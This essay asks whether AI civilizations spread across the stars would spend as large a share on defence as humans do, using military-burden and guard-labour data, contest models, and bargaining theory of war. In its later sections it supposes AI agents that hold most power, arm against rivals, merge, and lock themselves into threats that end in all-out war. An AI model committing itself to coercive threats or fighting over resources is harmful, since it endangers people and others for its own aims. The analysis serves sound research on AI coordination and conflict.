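# Would spacefaring AI civilizations spend as much on defence as humans do?

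## Human military and guard-labour shares, and the argument for carrying them forward

Human societies spend part of what they produce on armies to defend against other states, and on police, prisons and guards to protect against their own members. Economists' estimates of this effort range from 2.5% of world output to more than a quarter of a country's workers, depending on how they measure it. If a civilization run by AI systems spreads to other stars, it might also spend a steady share of its resources on weapons and guards, or that share might fall almost to zero or grow until little is left for anything else.

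A civilization's defence share is the fraction of its resources that it spends on deterring, resisting or preparing attacks, and on guarding against its own members. No statistical office measures it, but there are two partial measures, military burden and guard labour, which count different things in different units.

### Military burden

Military burden is military spending as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. The usual source is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or $352 per person (SIPRI 2026). That was 2.5% of world GDP, the highest burden since 2009.

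SIPRI's measure of military spending includes soldiers' pay and pensions, weapons, operations, military research, aid to other countries' armies, and paramilitary forces trained and equipped to fight as soldiers. It leaves out policing, civil defence and veterans' benefits. A military burden also excludes what war destroys. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union lost about a quarter of its national wealth to physical destruction.

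What counts as defence spending is partly a political choice. In 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035, of which 1.5 points may go on loosely "defence- and security-related" spending, such as protecting infrastructure. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily towards its target.

Even under one definition, the share of output spent on the military varies widely between countries and over time. In 2025 Mexico spent 0.7% of its GDP on the military, China 1.7%, the United States 3.1% and Russia 7.5%. Ukraine spent 40%, up from 3.7% in 2016, which it could afford partly because its partners sent $52.2 billion to support the state budget. Total war, in which a state turns most of its economy over to fighting, has pushed the share higher still. The United States spent 1% of its national income on the military in 1939 and 42% in 1943, when Germany reached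 70%. One country's burden can therefore rise fortyfold in four years, with the same people and much the same technology. A figure like 2.5% is an average across countries in very different situations at a fairly peaceful time.

### Guard labour

In *Guard Labor*, the economists Bowles and Jayadev (2004) tried to measure a wider category that covers all the work that goes into protecting property and enforcing discipline. They started from Vilfredo Pareto's remark that people put their efforts either into producing goods or into appropriating goods that others have produced, and they added the work of preventing such appropriation. They count soldiers, arms workers, police, private guards, court and prison staff and workplace supervisors as guard labour, as well as, less obviously, prisoners and the unemployed.

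The reason lies in a simple model of an economy. An employer cannot write a contract that specifies how hard someone works. So the employer pays a little more than the worker could get elsewhere, hires supervisors to watch, and dismisses the people they catch slacking. Dismissal frightens people only if other jobs are hard to find, which gives unemployment a part in keeping order. The state, meanwhile, taxes profits to pay for police, prisons and soldiers. The owners' wealth then grows at the rate

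k = (1 − τ)π(h) − δ(h, τ)

where τ is the tax rate, h the level of employment, π the rate of profit before tax, and δ the fraction of wealth that theft and confiscation remove in each period. A higher tax eats into profits but reduces theft. Very high employment makes workers expensive to discipline, while low employment brings more property crime. A government acting for the owners would trade these effects off against each other, and it would normally settle on some guards, some prisoners and some unemployment. Hence the inclusion of all of them, odd as it looks to file a jobless person under guarding.

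On this definition, 26.1% of the US labour force did guard labour in 2002, up from 6.0% in 1890. This figure is the source of the often repeated claim that one in four American workers is a guard of some kind. Most of the rise came between 1929 and 1948, when the share jumped from 6.9% to 18.9%. Supervisors accounted for about 70% of the increase. Bowles and Jayadev took their pre-war supervisor numbers from the census category of managers and administrators, so part of the jump may reflect changes in record-keeping.

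They have also published a much narrower count, which the economist Martin Hart-Landsberg describes. It covers police, private guards, prison officers, airport screeners and similar workers such as game wardens and parking enforcement officers, plus the armed forces, the military's civilian staff and the people who make weapons. The total was 5.2 million US workers in 2011, or about 3.4% of a labour force of about 154 million. A notice from the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles is a professor, quotes the pair's 2014 *New York Times* article as saying that guard labour's share had risen fivefold since 1890, when the homicide rate was much higher. The level of violence alone therefore doesn't explain the number of guards.

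A more recent estimate is higher still. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that the share of the labour force employed in guard labour rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. These figures fit smoothly with the 2004 series partly by luck, because the two studies count different groups. Petach and Wilson define guard labour by occupation, as jobs "devoted to labor extraction", meaning jobs that get work out of other people, which excludes the unemployed and prisoners. Without those two groups, the 2004 count falls to about one worker in five, so the later list of guarding occupations is presumably broader.

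### Whether supervisors belong in the count

Supervisors account for most of the gap between 3.4% and a quarter. In 2002 they made up 15.7 of the 26.1 percentage points of guard labour, while the military made up only 1.5. Excluding supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed leaves guard labour at roughly 5% of the labour force.

Supervisors are also the hardest group to count. From a US government dictionary of more than a thousand jobs, Bowles and Jayadev selected those that mainly involve dealing with people as their supervisor. These jobs made up 11.7% of the labour force in 1979. A survey for 1980 suggests how much the count depends on how supervision is defined: 19.7% of the labour force reported deciding the tasks, tools or pace of more than one subordinate, 15.4% could influence the pay, promotion or dismissal of more than one, and 10.6% did both.

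The deeper objection is that supervisors help to produce things. Econlib (2007), an economics website, argued that if supervision added nothing to output, a firm could profit by dropping it, and workers could profit by leaving to become their own bosses. It also cited the economic historian Douglass North, who estimated that half of US output consists of "transaction processing" and considered that work valuable because it makes production more efficient by making property rights function.

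This argument succeeds against the claim that supervisors are useless, but it is weaker against the 2004 paper, which never made that claim. Bowles and Jayadev describe guard labour as unproductive in an old technical sense and add that it may well be necessary. In their model, a firm that sacked its supervisors would get less effort from everyone else, so sacking them would not be an easy way to raise profits. They also concede that real jobs mix guard labour with productive work, since a foreman watches the workers and also fixes technical problems. Petach and Wilson offer some evidence that supervisors serve to discipline workers. They find that a rise in the share of supervisory jobs lowers the wages of non-supervisors, which fits the idea that firms can watch people instead of paying them well. This finding doesn't show how much of a supervisor's day is spent watching.

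The reason humans need guard labour matters more for a forecast about other kinds of agent. Bowles and Jayadev trace much of this labour to conflicts over things that contracts can't fully specify and easily enforce, mainly effort at work. If they are right, much of the broad figure reflects humans' difficulty in making binding promises to one another, and agents that were better at making them would not need that part of the guard labour.

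The figure also varies a lot among human societies with similar technology. Supervisors were 4.4% of the labour force in Sweden in 2002, and about three times that in the United States. Total guard labour (excluding police and private guards, for which comparable data were missing) ranged from a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to over a fifth in Britain and America. Some of this difference is only apparent, because neighbours and colleagues in Switzerland may do, unpaid, what Americans call the police to do. Even so, the range seems too wide for the share to be a constant of social life.

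Guard labour is measured in workers, so it leaves out machines that guard. In the 1980s, American trucking companies fitted their lorries with trip recorders that logged speed and idle time, and drivers slowed down. Bowles and Jayadev could not count the people who built those recorders, or the recorders themselves. A headcount would mean little in a civilization of software, where the comparable quantity would be the share of energy, matter and computation that goes into guarding.

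### The extrapolation as an argument

John Stuart Mill complained in 1848 that a great part of the world's talent goes into people "merely neutralizing one another". Mill thought good government could reduce the waste to very little. The extrapolation from the human record takes the gloomier view that it will always be with us. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Rivalry has always cost human societies a noticeable share of their resources.
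2. The future will contain rivals too.
3. Whatever made rivalry cost humans that much will hold for those future rivals as well.
4. So a similar share will be lost for as long as civilization lasts.

People who make the argument informally tend to leave out the premise that conditions will be similar, although the conclusion depends almost entirely on it. It is hard to deny that rivalry has always used up some resources, and it is plausible that the future will contain rivals, though a single power might end up in charge of everything. But we can't infer from either claim how large a share rivals will spend. Human shares have included both 0.7% and 70%, so "a similar share" has no meaning until someone says which human conditions the future will resemble.

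Carrying these shares forward "for as long as civilization lasts" also assumes that the spending recurs. A civilization that spends 2% of its output on defence every year spends 2% of its total output, however long it lasts. If it instead spent ten years' output on fortifications and then needed nothing more for a million years, its defence share over that time would be about 0.001%.

Whether defence took 2% or 25% of a galaxy's output, the loss would be larger in absolute terms than anything in human experience. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so if all stars count alike, a 2% share is the output of at least two billion stars and a 25% share is the output of at least 25 billion. A single star like the Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses.

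Suppose civilization settles the galaxy with probability p and spends a share s of its resources on defence. If value is proportional to the resources left over, the expected value is p(1 − s)V, where V is the value of the whole galaxy put to good use. If p is 50%, cutting s from 2% to zero is worth as much as raising p to 51%, while cutting s from 25% to zero is worth as much as raising p to about 67%. A permanent military burden at today's world average would reduce the value of the future only modestly. A permanent guard-labour share on the broad count would be one of the larger things that could go wrong, assuming all of that guarding is a loss, which the dispute over supervisors makes doubtful.

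### A civilization of AI agents among the stars

To see whether the human conditions carry over, we can consider a future in which AI agents, meaning software systems that pursue goals of their own, hold most of the power and have settled many star systems. Nothing they build or send travels faster than light. They may share one set of goals or have many, and some of them may want what others have.

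Such agents would differ from human states in ways that bear on defence. A human government can break a treaty it has signed, whereas an AI agent could perhaps rewrite itself so that it has to keep its word. AI agents might also be able to read one another's code, while human negotiators have to guess at intentions from behaviour. And AI agents can copy themselves, so an army or a police force could consist of agents that start out with identical goals, though it is unclear how long the goals would stay identical.

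Distance differs from the other three because it takes away the fast communication that humans have. A message crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so getting a reply from there takes more than eight years, and a signal takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Agents that far apart cannot consult in a crisis, and each sees the others only as they were long ago.

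One view is that agents able to make binding promises and check each other's intentions would settle their conflicts by agreement, so the defence share would be close to zero. The opposite view is that rivals who cannot stop competing would put so many resources into outdoing each other that most of the future's value would be lost, more than nine tenths of it in some versions.

An early paper, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), offers support for both views. It considers emulations, software models that reproduce the behaviour of particular human brains. Copies of one trusted emulation could police a country if fresh copies replaced them before their values shifted, though there might be as many of them as there are other residents. Powers that mistrusted each other could enforce treaties through joint teams, with each contributing copies of its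 own trusted emulations. Shulman warned that without such an order, competition among interstellar colonizers could favour those that use almost all the resources they can reach to colonize faster. The emulations would have to establish a common order before dispersing into space, because it would not be feasible afterwards.

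## What determines the share spent on arms

AI civilizations would spend the same share of their resources on defence as humans do only if the causes of human defence spending also apply to them. Human households, for example, have always spent a noticeable part of their income on food, but we wouldn't expect the same of a civilization of software, which doesn't need food. So before asking whether AI agents would spend 2.5% of their resources on defence, or 25%, we need to explain why humans spend what they do.

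Economists have a theory of arms spending that doesn't depend on human anger or pride, so it is a fair starting point for agents that may have neither. It treats arming as an investment. A party can put resources into making things, or into taking what others make and defending what it has. If nothing prevents it, a self-interested party will usually do some of each.

### The contest model

In 1954, the economist Haavelmo modelled the choice of how much to spend on arms, but his work had little effect on his colleagues. Jack Hirshleifer and others took up the problem again in the late 1980s, and *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) sets out the standard version, the contest model. The model assumes that the parties cannot write enforceable contracts to eliminate arms (Skaperdas, 2005, *Anarchy*), because no court or police force stands above them.

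Suppose that N equal parties each have resources R. Party i puts Eᵢ into production and Fᵢ into fighting, so that Eᵢ + Fᵢ = R. Force can transfer only a fraction κ of what the parties produce, the contestable fraction, and the rest is safe with whoever made it. Party i then ends up, on average, with

Vᵢ = (1 − κ)Eᵢ + pᵢκΣE

where ΣE is everyone's output added together and pᵢ is party i's chance of winning the contestable part. (We can also read pᵢ as the slice that the party could extort without a war.) That chance depends on arms:

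pᵢ = Fᵢᵐ / ΣFᵐ

The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. A party with twice the arms of its only rival wins two times in three if m = 1, and four times in five if m = 2. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, the parties fight over all output, so κ is 1. The extension to smaller values of κ only illustrates how the causes combine and is not fitted to data.

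To find the equilibrium, where no party gains by changing its own spending while the others keep theirs, we compare what one more unit of fighting costs with what it brings in. The cost is the output that the unit would have produced. The party would have kept 1 − κ of that output for certain and won back the contestable κ with probability 1/N, so the cost is 1 − κ + κ/N. The gain is a better chance at the pot. When everyone spends the same amount F, an extra unit raises one party's chance by m(N − 1)/(N²F), and the pot is κN(R − F). Multiplying these together and setting the gain equal to the cost gives

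κm(N − 1)(R − F)/(NF) = 1 − κ + κ/N

and solving for the share of resources that goes into fighting gives

F/R = κm(N − 1) / (N + κ(m − 1)(N − 1))

With two parties and κ = 1, this becomes m/(m + 1), which is Garfinkel and Skaperdas's result. With m = 1, it simplifies to

F/R = κ(N − 1)/N

which gives the following shares:

| Contestable fraction κ | 2 parties | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
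| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 4.5% | about 5% |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.09% | about 0.1% |

When everyone arms equally, nobody gains an advantage. Two parties that fight over all their output each get half of it on average, as they would with no arms, but arming halves the amount there is to divide. Yet neither can safely disarm alone, because the other could then take everything with a few weapons.

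### What changes the share and what doesn't

When m = 1, the share is proportional to κ. The 2.5% in the table matches the world's military burden in 2025 only because it assumes a κ of 5%. With two parties, a κ of 0.8 would reproduce Ukraine's 40%, and a κ of 0.014 would reproduce Mexico's 0.7%. That ordering makes sense, since a country fighting for its existence has far more at stake than one with no serious enemy. But a κ inferred from military spending can't also explain that spending. To explain it, someone would have to measure separately how much could be transferred by force. Decisiveness is no better known. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into wins. The contest model is therefore more useful for identifying which changes would matter than for predicting a number.

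Going from two rivals to infinitely many only doubles the share spent on arms, from κ/2 to κ. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) proves a related result for contests over a prize. As the number of contestants grows, their total spending approaches the value of the prize, even if the contestants differ. The exception is when the marginal return on effort is infinite at zero effort, as it is when m is below 1.

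The largest saving from any single merger comes when the last two powers merge. If a hundred powers merged into two, they would save about half of their arms spending. If those two then merged, they would save the rest, apart from the cost of guarding against the new power's own members. In space, arms spending would depend mainly on how many independent powers are within reach of one another, which depends on distance and the speed of light.

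The share spent on arms does not depend on total resources R, which cancel out of the formula. If every party becomes twice as rich, each has twice as much to spend on fighting, but there is also twice as much to fight over, so the share stays the same. Cheaper weapons don't lower the share either. If a unit of spending buys everyone ten times the firepower, the ratios between the parties' arms are unchanged. So a civilization with the energy of a billion stars and nearly free weapons would not spend a smaller share on arms for those reasons alone. Technology could still lower the share by making things harder to take, which would reduce κ. How much it could lower the share depends on the physics of attack and defence between stars.

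This cancellation assumes that only the ratio of arms matters. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a form in which the difference matters, so that 110 tanks against 100 are as good as 20 against 10. With two parties and all output contestable, each party (once it is rich enough to arm at all) then produces a fixed amount and puts everything else into arms, so growth would push the share spent on arms towards 100%. Economists use this form less, partly because many models that include it have no equilibrium in which each party picks a single level of arms. Under either form, being rich does not by itself lower a civilization's share.

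Higher decisiveness (m) raises the share, since each extra weapon has more effect on the outcome. With κ = 0.05 and two parties, raising m from 1 to 2 raises the share from 2.5% to 4.9%. But the formula is unreliable when m is far above 1. For a hundred parties with κ = 0.05 and m = 2, it gives 9.4%. This can't be an equilibrium, because a party that stopped arming would lose only the contestable 5%, so some parties would drop out of the contest.

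Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) shows that a standoff between armed rivals can last only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and the rivals' incomes stay above what they need to survive. If m is too high, one rival will probably win. A very decisive military technology might therefore lead to heavy spending for a while and then, under a single victor, hardly any spending on defence against rivals.

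### Unequal rivals, settlements and long futures

The equations assume that the parties are equal, but real powers never are. In the two-party version with all output contestable, inequality changes the share of its own resources that each party spends on arms more than it changes the total. Suppose two equally productive parties have resources of 120 and 80. With m = 1, each spends 50 on arms, which is 42% of the richer party's resources and 63% of the poorer one's, and together they still spend half of their combined resources. The poorer party spends a larger share because it has less to lose by neglecting production and as much to gain from the contested output. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power.

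If two parties have equal resources but one is four times as productive, the productive one arms half as much and wins only one time in three, because it gives up more output for each unit of resources it puts into weapons. Skaperdas connects this with the nomads of Central Asia, who repeatedly conquered richer and more settled states, but he warns against taking the result literally because it can fail when the parties' outputs depend on each other. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack‐and‐defense conflict with the gun‐and‐butter dilemma*, gave the two sides different roles and found that a defender may spend more on the conflict than its attacker.

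Rivals also settle more often than they fight, since war destroys things that both of them want. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, whether settling also reduces spending on arms depends on how the parties divide the goods. If each takes a share equal to its chance of winning a war, an extra gun is worth as much in negotiations as in battle. Both parties then still spend 50% on arms (with m = 1), and settling only avoids the destruction.

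Suppose instead that each side gets what it could expect from a war, and that the two then split equally what they save by avoiding it. If a fraction φ of output would survive the war, the share spent on arms falls to φm/(φm + 1). If the war would destroy 90% of output, the share is about 9%. The more destructive the war would be, the less an extra gun improves a side's bargaining position. With two parties and κ = 0.05, the share falls from 2.5% to about 0.26% under the same rule.

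Each side in these bargains still arms before it negotiates, and the threat of force holds the other side to the deal. Agents that could bind themselves in advance not to arm might avoid nearly all of this spending, but the contest model excludes that possibility by assuming that nobody can enforce a contract.

Another omission is time. When the same parties face each other repeatedly, each can punish a rival that arms too much, which makes restraint easier to sustain. But a long future can also encourage war. In a two-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the winner of a war eliminates its rival and never has to arm again. If two evenly matched parties care about the second period as much as the first, and m = 1, both prefer war now to a settlement when war would destroy less than 20% of the resources. If they cared half as much about the second period, that threshold would fall to about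 14%. AI agents that expected to last for millions of years would be very patient, but judging by this model, patience would not necessarily make them peaceful.

### Arms that last, and arms that make peace less attractive

The political scientist Fearon (2011) pointed out in *Arming and Arms Races* that nobody in the basic contest model decides whether to attack. The parties either always fight or automatically hand over goods according to the balance of arms. He also knew of no contest model in which arms accumulate over many periods, though real weapons last for years. In his own model, two equal states can each build one unit of arms per period, keep it, and attack whenever they like. An attack succeeds if the attacker has a large enough multiple of the defender's arms.

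The two states build arms until neither could win by adding one more unit before the other reacts. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, each state builds one unit. If it needs 1.5 times, each builds three, and if it needs 1.1 times, each builds eleven. The build-up grows without limit as the required advantage approaches zero. Fearon also found that states may fight at the outset if the build-up would cost them more than it was worth.

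If an arms build-up stops, its cost becomes a negligible share of output over a long enough future. But Fearon's simple version assumes that weapons never wear out, and real ones do. If a stable stock cost half a year's output and 5% of it wore out each year, upkeep would take 2.5% of output for as long as the rivalry lasted. The share a very old civilization spent on arms would then depend on how fast its weapons decayed or became obsolete, and hardly at all on the initial cost of building them.

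A later model by Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, includes two further reasons to arm. One is that arms affect how states settle disputes short of war, so a state may want a large army to get better terms on other issues, even if nobody plans an invasion. States can agree to arm less, but not so little that either would prefer to attack. Fearon calls this limit the war constraint.

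The other is a feedback loop, in which arming to deter an attack makes peace less attractive to the state that pays for the arms. Suppose two states each produce 100 a year and spend 10 of it on arms, so peace is worth 90 a year to each. A state that conquered the other could stop arming and collect some tribute, for a total of 120 a year, while the loser would have nothing. Attacking then pays only if the chance of winning is above 75%. If both states spend 30 on arms, peace is worth only 70, and a 58% chance of winning is enough. Each state then needs more arms to deter its rival, and paying for them lowers the value of peace again.

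The best-known explanation of costly arming, the security dilemma, is that peaceful states arm because they can't be sure that others are peaceful. Fearon's loop doesn't rely on that uncertainty, so even if agents might read each other's code, knowing a rival's intentions perfectly would not by itself stop the loop. His 1995 account of why wars happen also treats hidden information and the inability to commit as separate problems. Openness would still help, because in the 2011 model, states that are better at noticing a rival's build-up can stop at a lower level of arms. But to get close to zero, the agents would probably also need a way to make promises they couldn't later break.

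### The likely share and the expected share

Nobody knows what values κ, m and N would have for AI agents, or whether the agents could escape the contest by making binding deals. A forecast therefore has to cover several possible outcomes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the agents reach such deals and spend 0.1% of their resources on defence, and a 10% chance that they fail and spend 40%, about what Ukraine spends now. The most likely share is 0.1%. The expected share, which is the average weighted by probability, is

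0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40% ≈ 4.1%

This is well above today's world military burden, even though the forecaster is 90% confident that the true figure will be far below it.

The share spent on defence will probably be 0.1%, but the 4.1% average is the better measure of how much value the future can be expected to lose, at least if value is proportional to the resources left over after defence. Nearly all of that average comes from the unlikely outcome in which agreement fails. Halving the peaceful share to 0.05% would barely change the average, while halving the chance of failure to 5% would lower it to about 2.1%. Even if agents would usually reach agreement, most of the expected loss would therefore remain unless failures were very rare or took up a fairly small share of resources.

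The share spent on arms also depends on whether the civilization runs a single 10% risk of becoming an armed camp or its regions run that risk separately. If the risk is shared, the whole civilization will spend either 0.1% or 40%, not the average of 4.1%. If thousands of equally rich regions each run the risk independently, about a tenth of them will become armed camps, and the civilization as a whole will spend close to 4.1%.

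## Binding agreements, mergers and threats

Rivals in the contest model arm because nothing can hold them to a promise not to arm. AI agents might find a way to make binding promises, which could save them most of what humans spend on deterring one another. The same ability would also let them make threats they can't take back.

### Why rational parties fight

Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree to it beforehand without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, took this as the central puzzle about war. Rational parties know in advance that fighting is wasteful, so something must be stopping them from making a deal.

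Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 10. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.9, and the war costs each side 1. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, so any split that gives A between 8 and 10 beats war for both. At even odds, fighting is worth 4 to each side, and A's share can be anywhere from 4 to 6. In Fearon's general version, with the prize scaled to 1, A's share can be anywhere from p − a to p + b, where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs of war. Unless the parties prefer gambles to sure outcomes, a deal is always possible as long as war costs something.

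Greed alone doesn't explain war, because a greedy state would rather make the same gains without fighting. Fearon found three things that could explain war between rational parties: private information, an inability to commit, and indivisible stakes.

Private information matters because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reasons to lie about them. If A and B were both sure of winning, each would demand at least 9 of the 10, and no split could satisfy both. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't persuade the Russians to be less confident, because they had no reason to believe a boast and proof would have revealed Japan's plan of attack.

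Two sides that can't commit to peace may go to war even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and a war would lose each side 1 unit. Their odds of winning are even, except that whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 7 − 1 = 6, so each side would need at least 6 of the 10 units to leave the other alone. They can't both have 6, although both would prefer a 5–5 split to a war. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because the victim of a successful surprise attack may not survive to punish it.

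Fearon thought that preventive wars, in which a declining power attacks a rising one that is still weak, were more common in practice. The rising power would gladly offer concessions to avoid the attack, but it can't promise not to take them back once it is strong. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Fearon doubted that many wars happen because the stakes can't be divided, since states can pay each other, trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France, and Mafia families have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

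### What binding promises would change

Agents that could bind themselves to agreements would no longer have the commitment problem. Even if striking first gave an advantage, two sides could agree to split the prize equally and give up surprise attacks. A rising power could permanently guarantee its neighbour a fixed share, which would remove the neighbour's reason to attack early.

Binding promises would also make lotteries usable for prizes that can't be divided. If A had a 0.9 chance of winning a war against B, the two could draw lots that gave A the same chance and avoid the losses of a war. Human states can't rely on this because A could lose the draw and attack anyway, which would raise its overall chance of getting the prize to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

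Private information is harder to get rid of. B could bind itself to give A a larger share if an agreed inspection confirmed that A had a secret weapon. A would then have a reason to prove its strength instead of using it. But B would learn from A's request for an inspection that there was something to look for. The arrangement also depends on how well agents can check such claims and promises.

Fearon's argument is about war, but most defence spending usually goes on preparing for wars that don't happen. His reasoning also applies to these preparations, because the arms of equal rivals cancel out.

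### Mergers and treaty-enforcing AIs

The most thorough way for two agents to end a rivalry is to merge into one. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared the agents' options with those of two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things that the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise because people who work for an organisation have their own aims.

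Dai argued that two AIs could escape both kinds of cost by building a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals, checking it during construction, and giving it everything they own. The new AI would have no separate aims, so there would be no lasting agency costs. Dai also thought that checking a new AI as it is built would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

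If both agents value resources in proportion to their quantity, an AI that maximizes a fixed weighted average of their goals will put everything into whichever goal gives the higher weighted return, and the other agent will get nothing. The parties could instead write a division of resources into the new AI's goal, or draw lots for the weights, so that an agent with a 90% claim would have a 90% chance of getting its way.

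Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves might all adopt one combined goal, perhaps with the help of a trusted third party. That process could stop with two groups left, because no third party would remain. In the contest model, two powers still spend about half as much on arms as a hundred would.

In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If so, they could do without armies and without much of the guard labour that humans need. He also pointed out that some AIs might be unable to merge. An AI that humans can shut down or alter apparently could not merge with one that they can't.

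A treaty would leave both parties in existence and restrict only what they do to each other. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could enforce one. The parties would build an AI with the goal of enforcing the treaty and give it the power to do so. They would store copies in several places, so that nobody could easily destroy them all, and would reload the original to check that later versions had kept its goals. They would also need to verify that every military and police AI on both sides was built to obey the treaty. MacAskill expects both sides would probably want some treaties of this kind, to avoid the losses from war and economic conflict.

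A treaty-enforcing AI would count towards the defence share, since it would need enough force to stop a cheater. If the parties had disarmed, it would only have to outmatch whatever a cheater could build before being noticed, which might be very little. Stationing enforcers light years away would be harder.

Both schemes assume that agents are extremely good at coordinating, but the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree. Today's AI systems cannot merge in Dai's sense. Their goals, if they have any, may not be stored in a separate part of the neural network that another AI could read and average with its own. If coordination improves slowly, AIs could hold much of the power for a long time while cooperating only somewhat better than humans do, through laws, alliances and deals that sometimes fail.

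That period may not matter much in the very long run. Suppose AI powers spent 40% of their resources on defence for 10,000 years, then learned to make reliable deals and spent 0.1% for the next ten million years. Their overall average would be about 0.14%. The early period would matter far more if it had permanent effects, such as commitments that nobody could undo or settlements that had spread too far apart to negotiate.

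### Who gets what

Even if agreements could be enforced perfectly, the parties would still have to agree on the terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that in nearly all international cooperation, states first bargain over the terms and then have to make each other keep them. A long future makes enforcement easier, because a cheat has more to lose. But it also makes the terms more important, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon thought this explained the early arms competition of the Cold War better than theories based only on enforcement.

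Very patient agents could hold out for a long time. Take an agent that can have 50% of a steady income forever if it settles now, or 51% if it waits, with nothing in the meantime. If it discounts the future by 1% a year, it would wait almost two years for the extra point. If it discounts by 0.001% a year, it would wait almost 2,000 years. Both sides could stay armed throughout.

Arms also affect the terms of an agreement, so an enforced peace can leave the motive to arm intact. If A and B are equally likely to win a war, they can settle on anything from 4 to 6 for A, with a midpoint of 5. If A builds enough weapons to raise its chance of winning to 0.9, the range rises to 8 to 10 and the midpoint to 9. If they always settle at the midpoint, those weapons are worth 4 to A, even though nobody fires them and both sides keep the agreement.

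B has the same motive, of course, so both may pay for weapons and still split the prize 5–5.

How much bargaining parties waste on arms depends on the rule for dividing the prize. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, modelled parties that buy guns to improve their position before they settle. They found that when the parties were alike, both did best under the rule that gave the least weight to what each could get by fighting. They suggested that norms against making threats, which can look like empty talk, might therefore save resources. A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade between the two sides. At least one of its rules can support a peace with no arms if the gains from trade are large, but all of them lead to some arming if the gains are small.

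An agent that has already armed has no reason to accept such a rule. Once A has a 0.9 chance of winning, it can get 8 by fighting, so it will refuse an even split. An agreement saves the cost of weapons only if it limits arms directly or binds the parties before they build any.

Agents might manage this by merging before they arm and weighting each side's goal in the merged agent by how they predict an arms race and a war would have gone. If A would have reached a 0.9 chance of winning, it would get its 9 without building anything. B would do no worse than if it had lost the race and then settled, and it would save the money. This seems right for two agents that meet before arming and agree about how the race would have gone.

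The agents may find it hard to agree, since nobody can observe an arms race that never happened. Each side would have reasons to exaggerate its factories and weapon designs. A weaker but fast-growing side might stall until its position improved. If the weights in a merger depend on how well each agent could have fought, each gains by looking strong. Agents that expected to merge might therefore overinvest in mines, shipyards and weapons research, which would in effect be a way of arming.

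Agents that expect to meet strangers later have a stronger reason to arm beforehand, because the weapons they have when they meet determine the minimum they will accept in a deal. Merging early therefore looks more promising for agents that develop together on one planet than for civilizations that first make contact after millions of years apart. It also can't help against agents that have no interest in a deal.

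### Commitment races

Agents that can bind themselves to peace can also bind themselves to fight unless they get their way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher and forecaster, argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that AIs could get into the same situation. An agent that chooses actions purely by their expected consequences threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself. So each such agent has a reason to commit before the others do, which means committing with less thought and knowledge than it could have had. An agent is early enough if it commits before it learns, or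 correctly guesses, what another has committed to, even if the other committed earlier in time.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each decide to resist bullies and punish them heavily. But they use different mathematical definitions of a fair split, so they disagree slightly about what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war, although neither wanted more than it thought was fair.

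Kokotajlo argues that even such clever agents might not foresee this, because the incentive to commit early discourages them from thinking it through. He agrees that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among humans today, but humans can't make themselves vengeful for life whenever they choose, whereas an AI perhaps could by changing its code.

The clash can happen without any disagreement about fairness. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done.

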